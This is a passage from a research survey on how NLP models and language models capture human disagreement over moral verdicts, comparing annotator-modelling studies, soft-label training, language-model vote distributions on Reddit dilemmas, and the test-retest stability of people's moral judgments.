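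Opt-ICL could still provide a useful test. The Reddit users in Plepi and colleagues' study gave about 16 verdicts each, roughly as many answers as Opt-ICL had for each irony annotator. If people's moral verdicts follow from stable values, those 16 verdicts should predict a person's next verdict better than 16 opinions about irony predict the next opinion. The length of the stories would be an obstacle, since a 3,000-token prompt holds only about five 600-token anecdotes. A fair comparison would also need the same people to label both moral and non-moral items, in panels of the same size.

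## Studies that test moral and non-moral data together

Nobody appears to have run the fair comparison just described. A weaker version would be to take existing data on moral verdicts and on other subjects, train the same model once on majority votes and once on label distributions, and compare the gains. No published study seems to have done that either. Kurniawan and colleagues came closest, but only one of their six data sets is moral, and it records the moral concerns in a comment, not verdicts on anyone's conduct.

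One reason for the gap is that collections of disagreement data usually leave out morality. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines eight data sets into TID-8, which covers inference, sentiment, emotion, hate speech and humour, among other tasks, but not morality. The data sets that Belay and colleagues clustered don't cover it either. Results vary a good deal even without moral data. With one language model, Deng and colleagues' representations of each annotator raised accuracy from 63.0% to 70.0% on emotions, but at best from 75.1% to 76.7% on offensiveness.

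Several studies apply the same method to moral and non-moral data, but none tests exactly whether training on soft labels works better than training on majority votes.

### Reddit verdicts and six other data sets

The most useful of these studies is *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, by Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024). They added an arbitrary symbol for the annotator to each text, let the model learn what the symbol meant, and scored its predictions on individual labels. For moral data, they used the r/AmITheAsshole verdicts that Plepi and colleagues had collected, limited to the 2,500 most active users. The baseline appears to take only the text as input.

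| Data | Votes per text | Labels per annotator | Alpha | F1, text alone | F1, with annotator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral verdicts on Reddit | 6.3 | 47 | 0.58 | 53.3 | 58.5 | 5.2 |
| Offensiveness (MD-Agreement) | 5.0 | 66 | 0.36 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 4.7 |
| Hate speech (Gab) | 3.1 | 4,807 | 0.25 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 8.0 |
| Hate speech (HS-Brexit) | 6.0 | 1,120 | 0.35 | 68.6 | 77.6 | 9.0 |
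| Abuse of chatbots | 3.0 | 1,521 | 0.65 | 85.9 | 88.5 | 2.6 |
| Emotions | 3.6 | 2,576 | 0.27 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 1.6 |
| Misogyny, in Arabic | 3.0 | 943 | 0.52 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 0.4 |

The gain on moral judgments ranks third of seven. Offensiveness is the fairest comparison because the two data sets have similar panels and a similar number of labels per person. Their gains of 5.2 and 4.7 points are too close to distinguish. The moral baseline was also much weaker, which left more room for improvement.

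Alpha is higher for the moral verdicts than for hate speech or offensiveness, so these Reddit users disagreed less about who was in the wrong than other annotators did about which posts were hateful or offensive. Some of that agreement may be artificial, because the data keep only two of the forum's five verdicts and users can read one another's comments.

One result does set the moral data apart. Sarumi and colleagues also tried describing each annotator by two averages, one of the texts they had labelled positive and one of the texts they had labelled negative. This description alone changed F1 by at most one point on the six other data sets, but added 5.3 points on the Reddit verdicts. Combining it with the symbol added 7.1 points on the Reddit verdicts. Perhaps the kinds of behaviour a user has condemned before help predict what that user will condemn next, as they would if people's verdicts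 followed from stable priorities. But Reddit users choose which stories to answer, so the averages also reflect which stories attract them.

Sarumi and colleagues then drew about 3,000 subsamples from the seven data sets and found that performance depended more on the number of labels per annotator than on the number of annotators or texts. This supports the suspicion that the ten-point gain Ren and colleagues found on MFTC was due in large part to its annotators having labelled thousands of tweets each. That can't be the whole explanation, since the emotion annotators also gave thousands of labels each and the gain on the emotion data was only 1.6 points.

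Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured the benefit of knowing the annotator in a way that allows comparison across tasks. They trained one model to predict an answer $Y$ from an item $X$ alone and another that also had information $r$ about the person. The usable information in $r$ is the drop in cross-entropy on people absent from training:

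$$I = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, r)$$

The researchers tested this on four datasets, covering hate speech, the safety of chatbot conversations, an American opinion survey and a collection of moral judgments called ValuePrism. A person's past answers contained usable information in all four datasets. The researchers also sorted people into clusters, each with a written description of its values. Two clusters preserved 60% of the information for chatbot safety and 51% for the opinion survey, but clustering preserved much less for hate speech and moral judgments.

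The "raters" in ValuePrism appear to be some 4,000 values, not people, and each one's answers presumably record whether that value favours or opposes an action. If so, the result describes how values differ from each other and is not evidence that people's moral disagreements are too varied to fit a few groups.

### New annotators and missing labels

Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation*, asked how many labels a model needs from an annotator it wasn't trained on. They first trained a model with separate heads for a small group of annotators. For each new annotator, they started from that model and trained it further on 16 to 128 of the annotator's labels.

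They tested this on HS-Brexit, the Gab Hate Corpus and their own moral data set, the Moral Foundations Subjective Corpus. For that corpus, 24 students at a private American university read the same 2,000 Reddit posts and labeled whether each post had moral content. The baseline model had a separate head for each annotator and was trained on all the labels.

The largest gain on HS-Brexit, about four points of F1, relied on training examples balanced between posts that the new annotator considered hateful and posts that they did not. Golazizian and colleagues call this version an oracle because choosing such a set requires already knowing the annotator's answers. In a more realistic version with 128 randomly chosen examples, adaptation gained 1.5 points on moral content, 0.8 on HS-Brexit and 2.4 on Gab, using RoBERTa as the language model and half of the annotators in the first group. The 0.8-point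 gain on HS-Brexit is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

The savings are also slightly smaller than reported, because the published budgets leave out the newcomers' labels. On the moral data, the best result reportedly used 25% of the labels, but counting 128 labels from each of 18 newcomers raises that to 31%, which is still a large saving.

None of these models was trained on majority votes or soft labels. But the moral corpus would suit a comparison of the two well, because having 24 votes per post would avoid most of the problems with small annotator panels.

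Another way to deal with sparse labels is to guess the missing ones. *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues, 2023) treated a data set as a mostly blank table with a row for each text and a column for each annotator. Its methods filled in each blank from patterns in the existing labels, for example from the labels of people who usually agreed with that annotator.

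Their closest dataset to moral data was *Social Chemistry*, a collection of rules of thumb such as "It's okay to have abortion." Its annotators estimated how many other people would accept each rule, on a scale from almost nobody to everybody, rather than saying whether they accepted it themselves. Two annotators who disagree about abortion can therefore both answer "controversial" and count as agreeing.

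Training on the completed tables didn't help. F1 on individual labels fell from 0.53 to 0.52 on *Social Chemistry*, and on Gab it either stayed at 0.89 or fell to 0.88, depending on the method. On politeness, F1 against majority labels fell from 0.38 to 0.34 with one method and to 0.22 with another.

The study does show why panel size matters. Lowmanstone and colleagues used two versions of *Social Chemistry*, one with 50 votes on each of 400 rules and one with five votes on each of about 8,000. With the method that best preserved both, filling in the missing votes moved the label distributions by an average KL divergence of 0.030 in the first version and 0.233 in the second. The divergence was nearly eight times as large for the same question, partly because the table with 50 votes per rule was already half full. A difference of that size between a moral and a non-moral data set could easily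 be mistaken for an effect of morality.

### Saving on labels

Active learning cuts labeling costs by choosing which items to label next. The usual version picks an item and collects all its labels. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) instead collected one annotator's label each time they picked an item. They chose the annotator at random or by one of three rules, such as preferring people who often gave the rarer labels.

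The comparison covered three data sets. DICES contains 990 conversations with a chatbot, and about 73 people judged whether each was safe. MFTC has about four votes per tweet, and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus (MHS) has about three per comment. The saving was the share of labels not yet bought when a model reached its best score on validation data.

Collecting labels one at a time reduced the number needed by 30% to 38% on DICES, but by less than 6% on MFTC tweets about care. Van der Meer and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of annotators available for each item. This is plausible, since a seventieth label on a conversation adds little, while a fourth label on a tweet may add a lot. The choice of annotator hardly affected the reduction. On DICES, choosing annotators at random reduced the number of labels needed by 37%, compared with 38% for the best selection rule.

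Most of the saving in labels on DICES also follows from the experiment's settings. Each round added one label for every training conversation, and training stopped after an initial round and 50 more. Models could therefore use at most 51 of the roughly 73 labels per conversation, which guarantees a saving of 30%. The best models used 45 to 51 labels per conversation, close to the limit. On MFTC, the rounds covered all the labels, so no saving was guaranteed.

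MHS doesn't fit the panel-size explanation either. It has only about three votes per comment, yet collecting single labels for randomly chosen comments saved 50% to 63% on the question of whether a comment dehumanised people. Ordinary active learning with random comments saved 60%, so choosing annotators did not cause the savings.

The study also can't show whether soft labels beat majority votes, because its full-data baseline already trained on soft labels. All the active-learning models predicted individual annotators' labels better than this baseline, on both moral and non-moral data. On care, for instance, the baseline's F1 was 51.2, while a model that ended up with 99.8% of the same labels reached 58.6, so the improvement must come from something else in the training. One difference is that the baseline's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, was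 ten times as high.

### Predicting disagreement from the text

Soft labels can teach a model which stories are divisive only if the model can distinguish them by their text, so it is useful to know whether text predicts disagreement less well for moral questions than for non-moral ones.

In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) trained RoBERTa to predict how much annotators disagreed on five data sets, two of them related to morality. They reported the mean squared error, where lower is better, and an F1 score after sorting the predictions into levels of disagreement.

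| Data | Votes per item | Mean squared error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action is less ethical? (*Scruples* pairs) | 5 | 0.165 | 34.2 |
| How many people accept this rule? (*Social Chemistry*) | 5 | 0.056 | 52.3 |
| Offensiveness | 3 | 0.086 | 66.0 |
| Sentiment | 5 | 0.114 | 11.8 |
| Politeness | 5 | 0.110 | 56.8 |

In Wan and colleagues' study, the moral tasks have both the highest and the lowest error. But error depends on how much disagreement varies within a data set. If annotators split the same way on every item, a model could reach zero error without using the text. A fair comparison would divide each error by the error from always guessing the data set's average, which Wan and colleagues don't report.

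RoBERTa's squared error of 0.165 on *Scruples* looks worse on inspection, because always guessing the same value might do about as well. *Scruples* defines disagreement as 1 minus the majority's share of the vote, which for five votes and two options can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Always guessing 0.2 would then give an error of at most 0.04, so an error of 0.165 makes sense only if the researchers stretched the scale to run from 0 to 1, as some of their examples suggest. On the stretched scale, always guessing the middle would give an error of 0.167 if 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes were equally common. RoBERTa may therefore have learned almost nothing about which pairs divide people, which would fit the earlier finding that soft labels closed only about a tenth of the gap on the same pairs.

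Wan and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no version of the task, in which the model predicted whether there was any disagreement. It always predicted no disagreement on both *Scruples* and *Social Chemistry*, and was wrong about 90% of the time on *Social Chemistry*. A model that always picks the rarer answer has failed to train, so this result isn't evidence that the text was uninformative about disagreement.

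Adding annotators' age, race, gender and other details seemed to reduce the error greatly, from 0.056 to 0.009 on *Social Chemistry* and from 0.086 to 0.033 on offensiveness. But the error fell only when the researchers copied each text once per annotator and attached one person's details to each copy. It didn't improve when they listed the whole panel's details beside a single copy, although this gave the model more information about the panel. The copying is therefore more likely than the details to have caused the improvement. If copies of one text landed in both the training and the test data, the model could have memorized the answer.

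A newer study, *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025), found disagreement about values easier to predict. It used arguments about public controversies, and annotators had marked the human values behind each one. One argument was that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas, which one annotator might read as an appeal to universalism and another as an appeal to achievement and personal security. As with MFTC, the annotators were interpreting someone else's values rather than stating their own.

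The researchers took the four annotators who had labeled the most arguments in common and tried to predict where they would differ on eight values. Models trained directly on disagreement reached an average F1 of 0.65 to 0.80. Models that predicted each annotator's labels and then checked whether the predictions differed reached only 0.25 to 0.36, worse than random guessing at 0.51. This is probably because, when each annotator rarely marks a value, the most likely prediction for all four is "absent", so the models predict agreement even where the annotators differ. Models with separate heads for each annotator can make the same error.

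Homayounirad and colleagues gave the direct models an advantage by balancing their data with paraphrases of arguments from the rarer class, which they couldn't do for the other models. Davani and colleagues had earlier found that the two approaches tracked disagreement about equally well on the Gab Hate Corpus. The contrast between the studies is suggestive at most, because their measures and models differ and the newer study has no non-moral data.

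### Majority labels in a prompt

In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) prompted six models, including GPT-4o mini, with 45 examples labelled for moral sentiment or for emotion. They kept the texts and their order fixed and changed only the labels, using either one annotator's or the aggregated ones. They then measured how well each model predicted further labels from the same source.

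The models followed the aggregated labels worse than most individuals' labels. On moral sentiment, the aggregated labels ranked 5.3rd out of six sources on average, against 3.5 for a random order. On emotions, they ranked 4.7th out of seven, against 4 for a random order. So aggregation seems to have done more harm on the moral data. But each group of annotators had only about 100 test texts, and the experiment compared aggregated labels with individual ones, not with label distributions.

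One annotator of the moral data marked "authority" whenever a text mentioned an authority figure. Models predicted that person's authority labels better in 11 of 12 tests after seeing examples from the same annotator. The habit was consistent enough for models to learn, but it reflects how the annotator read the instructions rather than a moral conviction. Some of the gain from modelling annotators on moral data may come from such habits.

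Lowmanstone and colleagues had GPT-3 predict how a particular person would label a text, given either the distribution of everyone's votes or only the majority label. Accuracy was higher with the distribution on *Social Chemistry* (50% against 45%), but higher with the majority label on hate speech (89% against 83%) and offensiveness (83% against 77%). This pattern would be expected if distributions help more on moral questions. But the percentages are consistent with about 20 predictions for *Social Chemistry*, 18 for hate speech and 30 for offensiveness, so each difference could be only one or two predictions.

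### The results side by side

The table gives the main results that cover both moral and non-moral data. F1 is always measured on individual labels and given in points. Kappa is Fleiss' kappa.

| Study | Task | Votes per item | Level of disagreement | Method | Gain | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarumi and colleagues | Moral verdicts | 6.3 | Alpha 0.58 | Symbol for each annotator | 5.2 | F1 |
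| Sarumi and colleagues | Offensiveness | 5 | Alpha 0.36 | Symbol for each annotator | 4.7 | F1 |
| Golazizian and colleagues | Moral content | 24 | Kappa 0.26 | Adapting to newcomers | 1.5 | F1 |
| Golazizian and colleagues | Hate speech (HS-Brexit) | 6 | Kappa 0.34 | Adapting to newcomers | 0.8 | F1 |
| Golazizian and colleagues | Hate speech (Gab) | About 3 | Alpha 0.25 | Adapting to newcomers | 2.4 | F1 |
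| Lowmanstone and colleagues | Acceptance of moral rules | 50 | Not given | Filling in missing labels | −1 | F1 |
| Lowmanstone and colleagues | Hate speech (Gab) | 3 to 4 | Alpha 0.25 | Filling in missing labels | −1 to 0 | F1 |
| Van der Meer and colleagues | Care in tweets (MFTC) | 3.7 | Very high or very low | Buying labels singly | 0.4% to 5.6% | Labels saved |
| Van der Meer and colleagues | Chatbot safety (DICES) | 72.8 | Medium | Buying labels singly | 30% to 38% | Labels saved |
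| Van der Meer and colleagues | Hate speech (MHS) | 3.4 | Medium | Buying labels singly | 3% to 63% | Labels saved |

Rows from different studies can't be compared, because the baselines differ even where the metric is the same. Within a study, only Sarumi and colleagues' two rows have similar panels and similar numbers of labels per person, and the gains in those rows are about equal. Golazizian and colleagues' three rows share a method, but their panels range from about three people to 24, and DICES can't be compared with MFTC because of the limit on rounds. The moral data didn't show the largest gain in any of the four studies, but none of the rows compares soft labels with majority votes.

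## How closely language models match human moral disagreement

Most of the models discussed so far learned from people's labels on the same task. A general-purpose language model such as GPT or Claude, without any training on such votes, will still give a verdict on the woman who kept her car from her brother. Several research groups have compared these models' answers with the way people split, to see how well the models reproduce moral disagreement without that training and whether they do worse on moral questions than on others.

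### Getting a distribution from a language model

A chatbot asked about the car story gives a single verdict. To get a distribution, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers. They can also read the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, such as "A" for "wrong" and "B" for "not wrong", or ask it what percentage of people would choose each verdict.

Repeated sampling works with any model but is noisy. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how social pressure shifts models' moral verdicts, samples 20 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose token probabilities aren't available. If a model has a 50% chance of giving a particular verdict, the share of 20 answers with that verdict will be off by about nine percentage points on average. The share also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely token,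 so the answers are normally all the same.

Sampling and token probabilities both measure how much the model's own verdict varies, while a stated percentage is the model's forecast of what people would say. A model could call the woman's refusal wrong every time and still correctly predict that four in ten readers would disagree.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared sampling labels from a model with asking it to state percentages, in 120 pairs of settings on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. On the items that divided people most, the stated percentages were closer to the human split in 98% of the pairs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because the sampling prompts asked for the most likely human label. A model that follows this instruction should return the majority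 label every time, however close it expects the vote to be.

*Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for percentages worked badly with four models of seven or eight billion parameters. The models often gave splits of 90–10 or 80–20, and their token probabilities when asked for a single label matched the votes better. But *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that percentages were consistently better than token probabilities for models trained to follow instructions, so the problem may be limited to certain small models or prompts.

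### The gap on Reddit dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, by Russo and colleagues, makes the most direct comparison of human and model moral verdicts, using repeated sampling. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset draws on posts from July to December 2024 on r/AmITheAsshole, the forum that also supplied *Scruples*. Because language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral dilemma without the forum's jargon. They then asked it three times whether each rewrite came from the forum and kept only those it never flagged, which left 1,618 of 22,451 posts (7.2%). They also kept only two of the forum's five verdicts, treating them as acceptable and unacceptable. The final dataset has 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 per dilemma.

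They asked ten language models for a verdict and a short reason on each dilemma, as many times as there were human verdicts on it. The gap for dilemma $i$ is $|h_i - m_i|$, where $h_i$ is the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and $m_i$ is the share of the model's answers that called it acceptable. The first two rows below are their results. The other two follow from the dataset's composition, in which majority sizes are spread about evenly from 50% to 100%.

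| Forecast | Average gap | Gap where people were most divided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models, the best single ones | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Panel of all the models | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Complete certainty in the majority verdict | 0.25 | 0.45 |

On average, the best single models came no closer to the human split than a forecast of 50% for every dilemma. The appendix gives slightly better figures for two of them (0.23 for o1 and 0.24 for o3-mini), which make the panel's lead look very small. The models did well on clear-cut dilemmas but often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable", when people were divided.

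The panel draws each answer from a different model, so disagreement between models adds some variety. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender did not help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar 2024 result by Takemoto on the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. Models leaned the same way as people, but their responses were almost deterministic, while people's were more graded.

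Part of the gap on the Reddit dilemmas may come from the method. The voters read the original post, while the models read an abstracted retelling, which could leave out the detail that divided people. The 7.2% of posts that survived the filter may be unusual. Nobody asked the models to forecast the vote, and asking them to might have given a much smaller gap. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones could do better.

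### Prompting with sampled values

Russo and colleagues suspected that the models' verdicts varied too little because the models relied on too few values. They extracted the values mentioned in people's and models' explanations and grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

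Their remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, puts a wider range of values into the prompt. Let $G_0$ be the frequency with which people mention each of the 60 values across the whole dataset. Each topic $t$ gets its own distribution of values,

$$G_t \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha G_0), \qquad \alpha = 10$$

A larger $\alpha$ would keep every topic closer to the overall frequencies. For each answer, the program samples a small profile from $G_t$, such as three values with weights that add up to 1, and prompts the model to judge the dilemma according to those weighted values. For the car story, one prompt might stress autonomy and responsibility, and the next might stress compassion and harmony.

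Dynamic Moral Profiling relies on prompting and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Like the output layer that Lourie and colleagues used on *Scruples*, it uses a Dirichlet distribution, but here the distribution describes the values people mention rather than how they vote. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which covers survey opinions, distinguishes between learning from human answer distributions and fine-tuning the language model. Dynamic Moral Profiling does neither, although it needs thousands of human comments.

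The average gap fell from the panel's 22 percentage points to 8, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement. On the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5. Profiles built from six moral foundations instead of the 60 values brought no improvement.

The average miss of 5 points looks too small. Even if a model's underlying probability equalled the human split on every divided dilemma, chance alone would produce an average miss of about 7 points with 32 answers per dilemma. Getting that down to 5 points would take about 64 answers. So either the divided dilemmas drew twice as many votes as the average dilemma, or something other than independent sampling narrowed the gap. The researchers also took the value frequencies from comments on the same dilemmas they tested, and they describe no held-out set, so the method still needs a test on new dilemmas. Success there would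 show that prompts can produce much of the variety in people's verdicts without any training on votes.

### Hate speech, emotions and surveys

Ni and colleagues measured the same kind of gap on their non-moral data. On items where at least a third of annotators dissented, models that stated percentages, without examples in the prompt, had average gaps of 0.19 to 0.29, depending on the task and the type of reasoning. The gap of 0.34 for GPT models on divided moral dilemmas is larger, but it came from sampling the models' answers. Sampling also did worse than asking for percentages on nearly all of the divided non-moral items, so the difference could easily come from the method used to get the answers.

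Their main question was whether reasoning helps. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which learned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On divided items, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the chat models to reason step by step helped in 70% of comparisons, but making the reasoning models think for longer did not reliably help.

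To find out why, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds. Training reasoning models on problems with one right answer would explain this, but 40 cases is a small sample, and none involved a moral verdict.

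*SimBench* is the best source for comparing subjects, because it puts moral and non-moral questions through one procedure. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 datasets. Their score compares a model's prediction $Q$ with the human distribution $P$, using the total variation distance (TV) and an even guess $U$ as the baseline:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\text{average of } \mathrm{TV}(P,U) \text{ over the dataset}}\right)$$

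A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even guess scores 0 on average. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Giving it time to reason lowered the score slightly, to 39.5.

The leading models did best on surveys of opinions and attitudes. They did worse on the Moral Machine's dilemmas and on choices between gambles, and their predictions of how funny people find jokes were often worse than guessing that answers were evenly spread. Moral dilemmas were therefore hard for them, but not unusually so. The same error also lowers the score more when people are more divided. A ten-point miss leaves a score of 75 if people typically split 90–10, but 0 if they typically split 60–40. A low score on moral dilemmas might partly reflect people being more evenly divided on them.

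Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and vanished at about 80% of the maximum entropy, which for two options is a split of roughly 76–24. Above that level, tuning lowered the score. However, the researchers read token probabilities from the base models and asked the tuned ones for percentages, so the different methods may account for some of the difference in scores.

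The same pattern appears in the Reddit results, where models match people on clear-cut dilemmas but fail on those that divide people. This pattern holds across 20 datasets on many subjects, so it isn't evidence that moral disagreement is especially hard for language models.

Adding examples to the prompt has had mixed results. In Ni and colleagues' tests, five examples improved predictions on hate speech but made them worse on chatbot preferences. Muscato and colleagues tried different ways of choosing and ordering examples on three datasets from the 2023 LeWiDi competition, and found that the order made little difference. Their cross-entropy of 0.24 on offensive tweets can't be compared with the winning team's 0.47, because even perfect predictions would have scored roughly 0.34 in the competition. The two figures must have been calculated differently, so they are not evidence that prompting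 beat the trained systems.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Language models look much better when researchers compare them only with the majority, but this can be misleading if the majority label leaves out the hard cases. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) criticises an earlier study, which found language models better than people at recognising moral values, for using a strict majority rule that excluded the more ambiguous content.

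Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, studied reasons as well as verdicts. They chose 500 short items from ETHICS, an older collection of moral judgments, and had three people label each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of items.

The models' reasons often differed from people's. One item was about whether someone should pay at a toll booth, with the excuse "No because I stole this car." All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the items about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38% of the time), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

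People also disagreed with each other about the reasons. The first two rows below give the number of principles both sides chose, divided by the number either side chose. The other rows give the share of identical answers.

| Reason given | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles behind judgments of excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
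| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

A person and a model agreed only somewhat less than two people did. The leading models differed more from people in how they agreed with each other, mostly far more than people did, much as the models on the Reddit dilemmas repeatedly used the same few values. Machidon and colleagues caution that a stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. Their five annotators also shared a broadly Central European background, and three votes per item are too few to measure a split. Still, the result means a model could match a vote of 6 to 4 on the car story without representing the considerations that divided the ten readers.

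### Whether training on distributions would close the gap

A gap between a prompted model's answers and the public's does not prove that training on label distributions would close it. The model may be overconfident, which a different temperature could fix, instruction tuning may have narrowed its answers, or the researcher may have asked for the model's own verdict instead of a forecast of people's answers. Testing whether such training helps requires an experiment like the one on *Scruples*, with one copy of a model trained on the votes and another on majority labels. The most similar experiments with language models cover topics other than moral judgment.

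Ni and colleagues trained two small language models on the share of people who chose each label. On randomly chosen texts, the better of the two matched the human split more closely than the best prompted model did on hate speech and all three emotion tasks, but not on chatbot preferences. They did not train a version on majority labels, so the advantage may come from training on thousands of labelled examples rather than from the label distributions.

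In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on the answer distributions of an American opinion survey. On questions absent from training, the fine-tuned model's average Wasserstein distance from the real answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. Adjusting a single temperature for all questions, without fine-tuning, reduced the distance to 0.17, which is more than half of the improvement. Training on some topics improved results on other topics only when they were related. Fine-tuning on answers from the game show *Family Feud* also reduced a model's creative ability.

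In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained three base models on more than 40 sources of varied answers. The first round of training for Opt-ICL, the LeWiDi winner, was much like this. They tested the models on seven new datasets, which included personality questionnaires, global opinion surveys and film reviews, but no moral verdicts. The trained models fitted the target distributions better than the base models in 10 of 21 cases, about as well in 10 and worse in one. The usual instruction-tuned versions fitted worse than the base models in 20 of the 21.

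Some recent projects train language models on moral dilemmas for purposes other than matching human disagreement. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) rewarded a model for reasoning consistently within a chosen ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, on 680 ambiguous scenarios. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned from a tournament in which it judged its own moral arguments, and reports that consistency can rise without any improvement in moral judgment. Such rewards may make a model less representative of a divided public, since they favour settling on an answer.

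The Moral Dilemma Dataset is large enough for the missing experiment. It has 1,618 dilemmas, with about 32 votes on each. Jo split slightly fewer items, 1,506 survey questions, between training and testing.

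## Whether split votes reflect error, ambivalence or opposed views

The Moral Dilemma Dataset can't show why people disagreed, because it records only one verdict per person. If a large group split evenly over the woman who kept her car from her brother, it might consist of two camps that would never change their answers, or of people who could each have gone either way that day. The vote counts would be the same in both cases.

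### Three ways to get an even split

Let $p_j$ be the probability that person $j$ answers "wrong" on a random day, and let $\bar p$ be the average over everyone. One vote from a random person has a variance of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is the sum of two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathrm{Var}(p_j) + \mathrm{E}[\,p_j(1-p_j)\,]$$

Suppose person $j$ votes yes with probability $p_j$, and $\bar p$ is the average of $p_j$ across people. The total variance of a vote is the variance between people, $\mathrm{E}[p_j^2] - \bar p^2$, plus the average variance within a person, $\bar p - \mathrm{E}[p_j^2]$. The sum is $\bar p - \bar p^2$, which depends only on $\bar p$, so a researcher with one vote per person can estimate the total but neither part.

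Asking the same people again separates the two. A person repeats their answer with probability $p_j^2 + (1-p_j)^2$, or $1 - 2p_j(1-p_j)$. Three publics that all split 50–50 would behave as follows:

| Public | Variance between people | Average variance within a person | Same answer on retest | Two different people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 0.25 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone flips a coin | 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
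| Half coin-flippers, the rest in two equal firm camps | 0.125 | 0.125 | 75% | 50% |

If $A_s$ is how often people agree with themselves and $A_o$ is how often two different people agree, the share of the variance that lies between people is

$$\frac{A_s - A_o}{1 - A_o}$$

This gives 1, 0 and 0.5 for the three publics, and it works with more than two labels. Inconsistent answers on retest also limit how accurate annotator-specific models can be. On average, a model can predict only half of a coin-flipper's answers, so even a perfect model of everyone in the mixed public would get only 75% right.

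Asking annotators to label the same items again can't identify every cause of disagreement. Annotators who change their answers may be ambivalent or careless, and those who repeat them may hold a firm view or have misread the instructions the same way twice.

### Moral verdicts, asked again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each one, somebody could save five people by causing one death. Participants rated the act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 as neutral. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make the stories harder to recognise.

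On average, 49% of the ratings changed. In 14% of cases the new rating was on the other side of the midpoint, and in another 11% it moved onto or off the midpoint. About three quarters of the ratings therefore stayed in the same category of "should", "should not" or "neither".

The correlation between a person's two ratings averaged 0.66. For numerical ratings, this correlation is roughly the share of variance between people, so about two thirds of the disagreement was stable over a week. The correlation would be lower for yes-or-no answers, about 0.46 if the ratings followed a bell curve.

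If people changed their answers because they had thought the dilemmas over, their new answers should last. To test this, 241 participants rated the dilemmas a third time. Those who had crossed the midpoint once were more likely to cross it again, with an odds ratio of 4.94. The odds ratio would be 5 if half the participants chose a side at random each time and the other half never changed sides. The match is partly luck, since the published figure comes from a regression that also adjusts for the person and the dilemma. Participants who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion accounted for only 19% of the crossings. Most of the instability therefore looks like wavering or noise rather than persuasion.

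Answers to these dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable for moral questions. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* cites retest correlations from 0.44 to 0.82 for other moral interviews and questionnaires, and Rehren found similar stability for dilemmas and two questionnaires in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also acknowledge that people's judgments may be more stable for real decisions than for stories in an online survey that pays one dollar.

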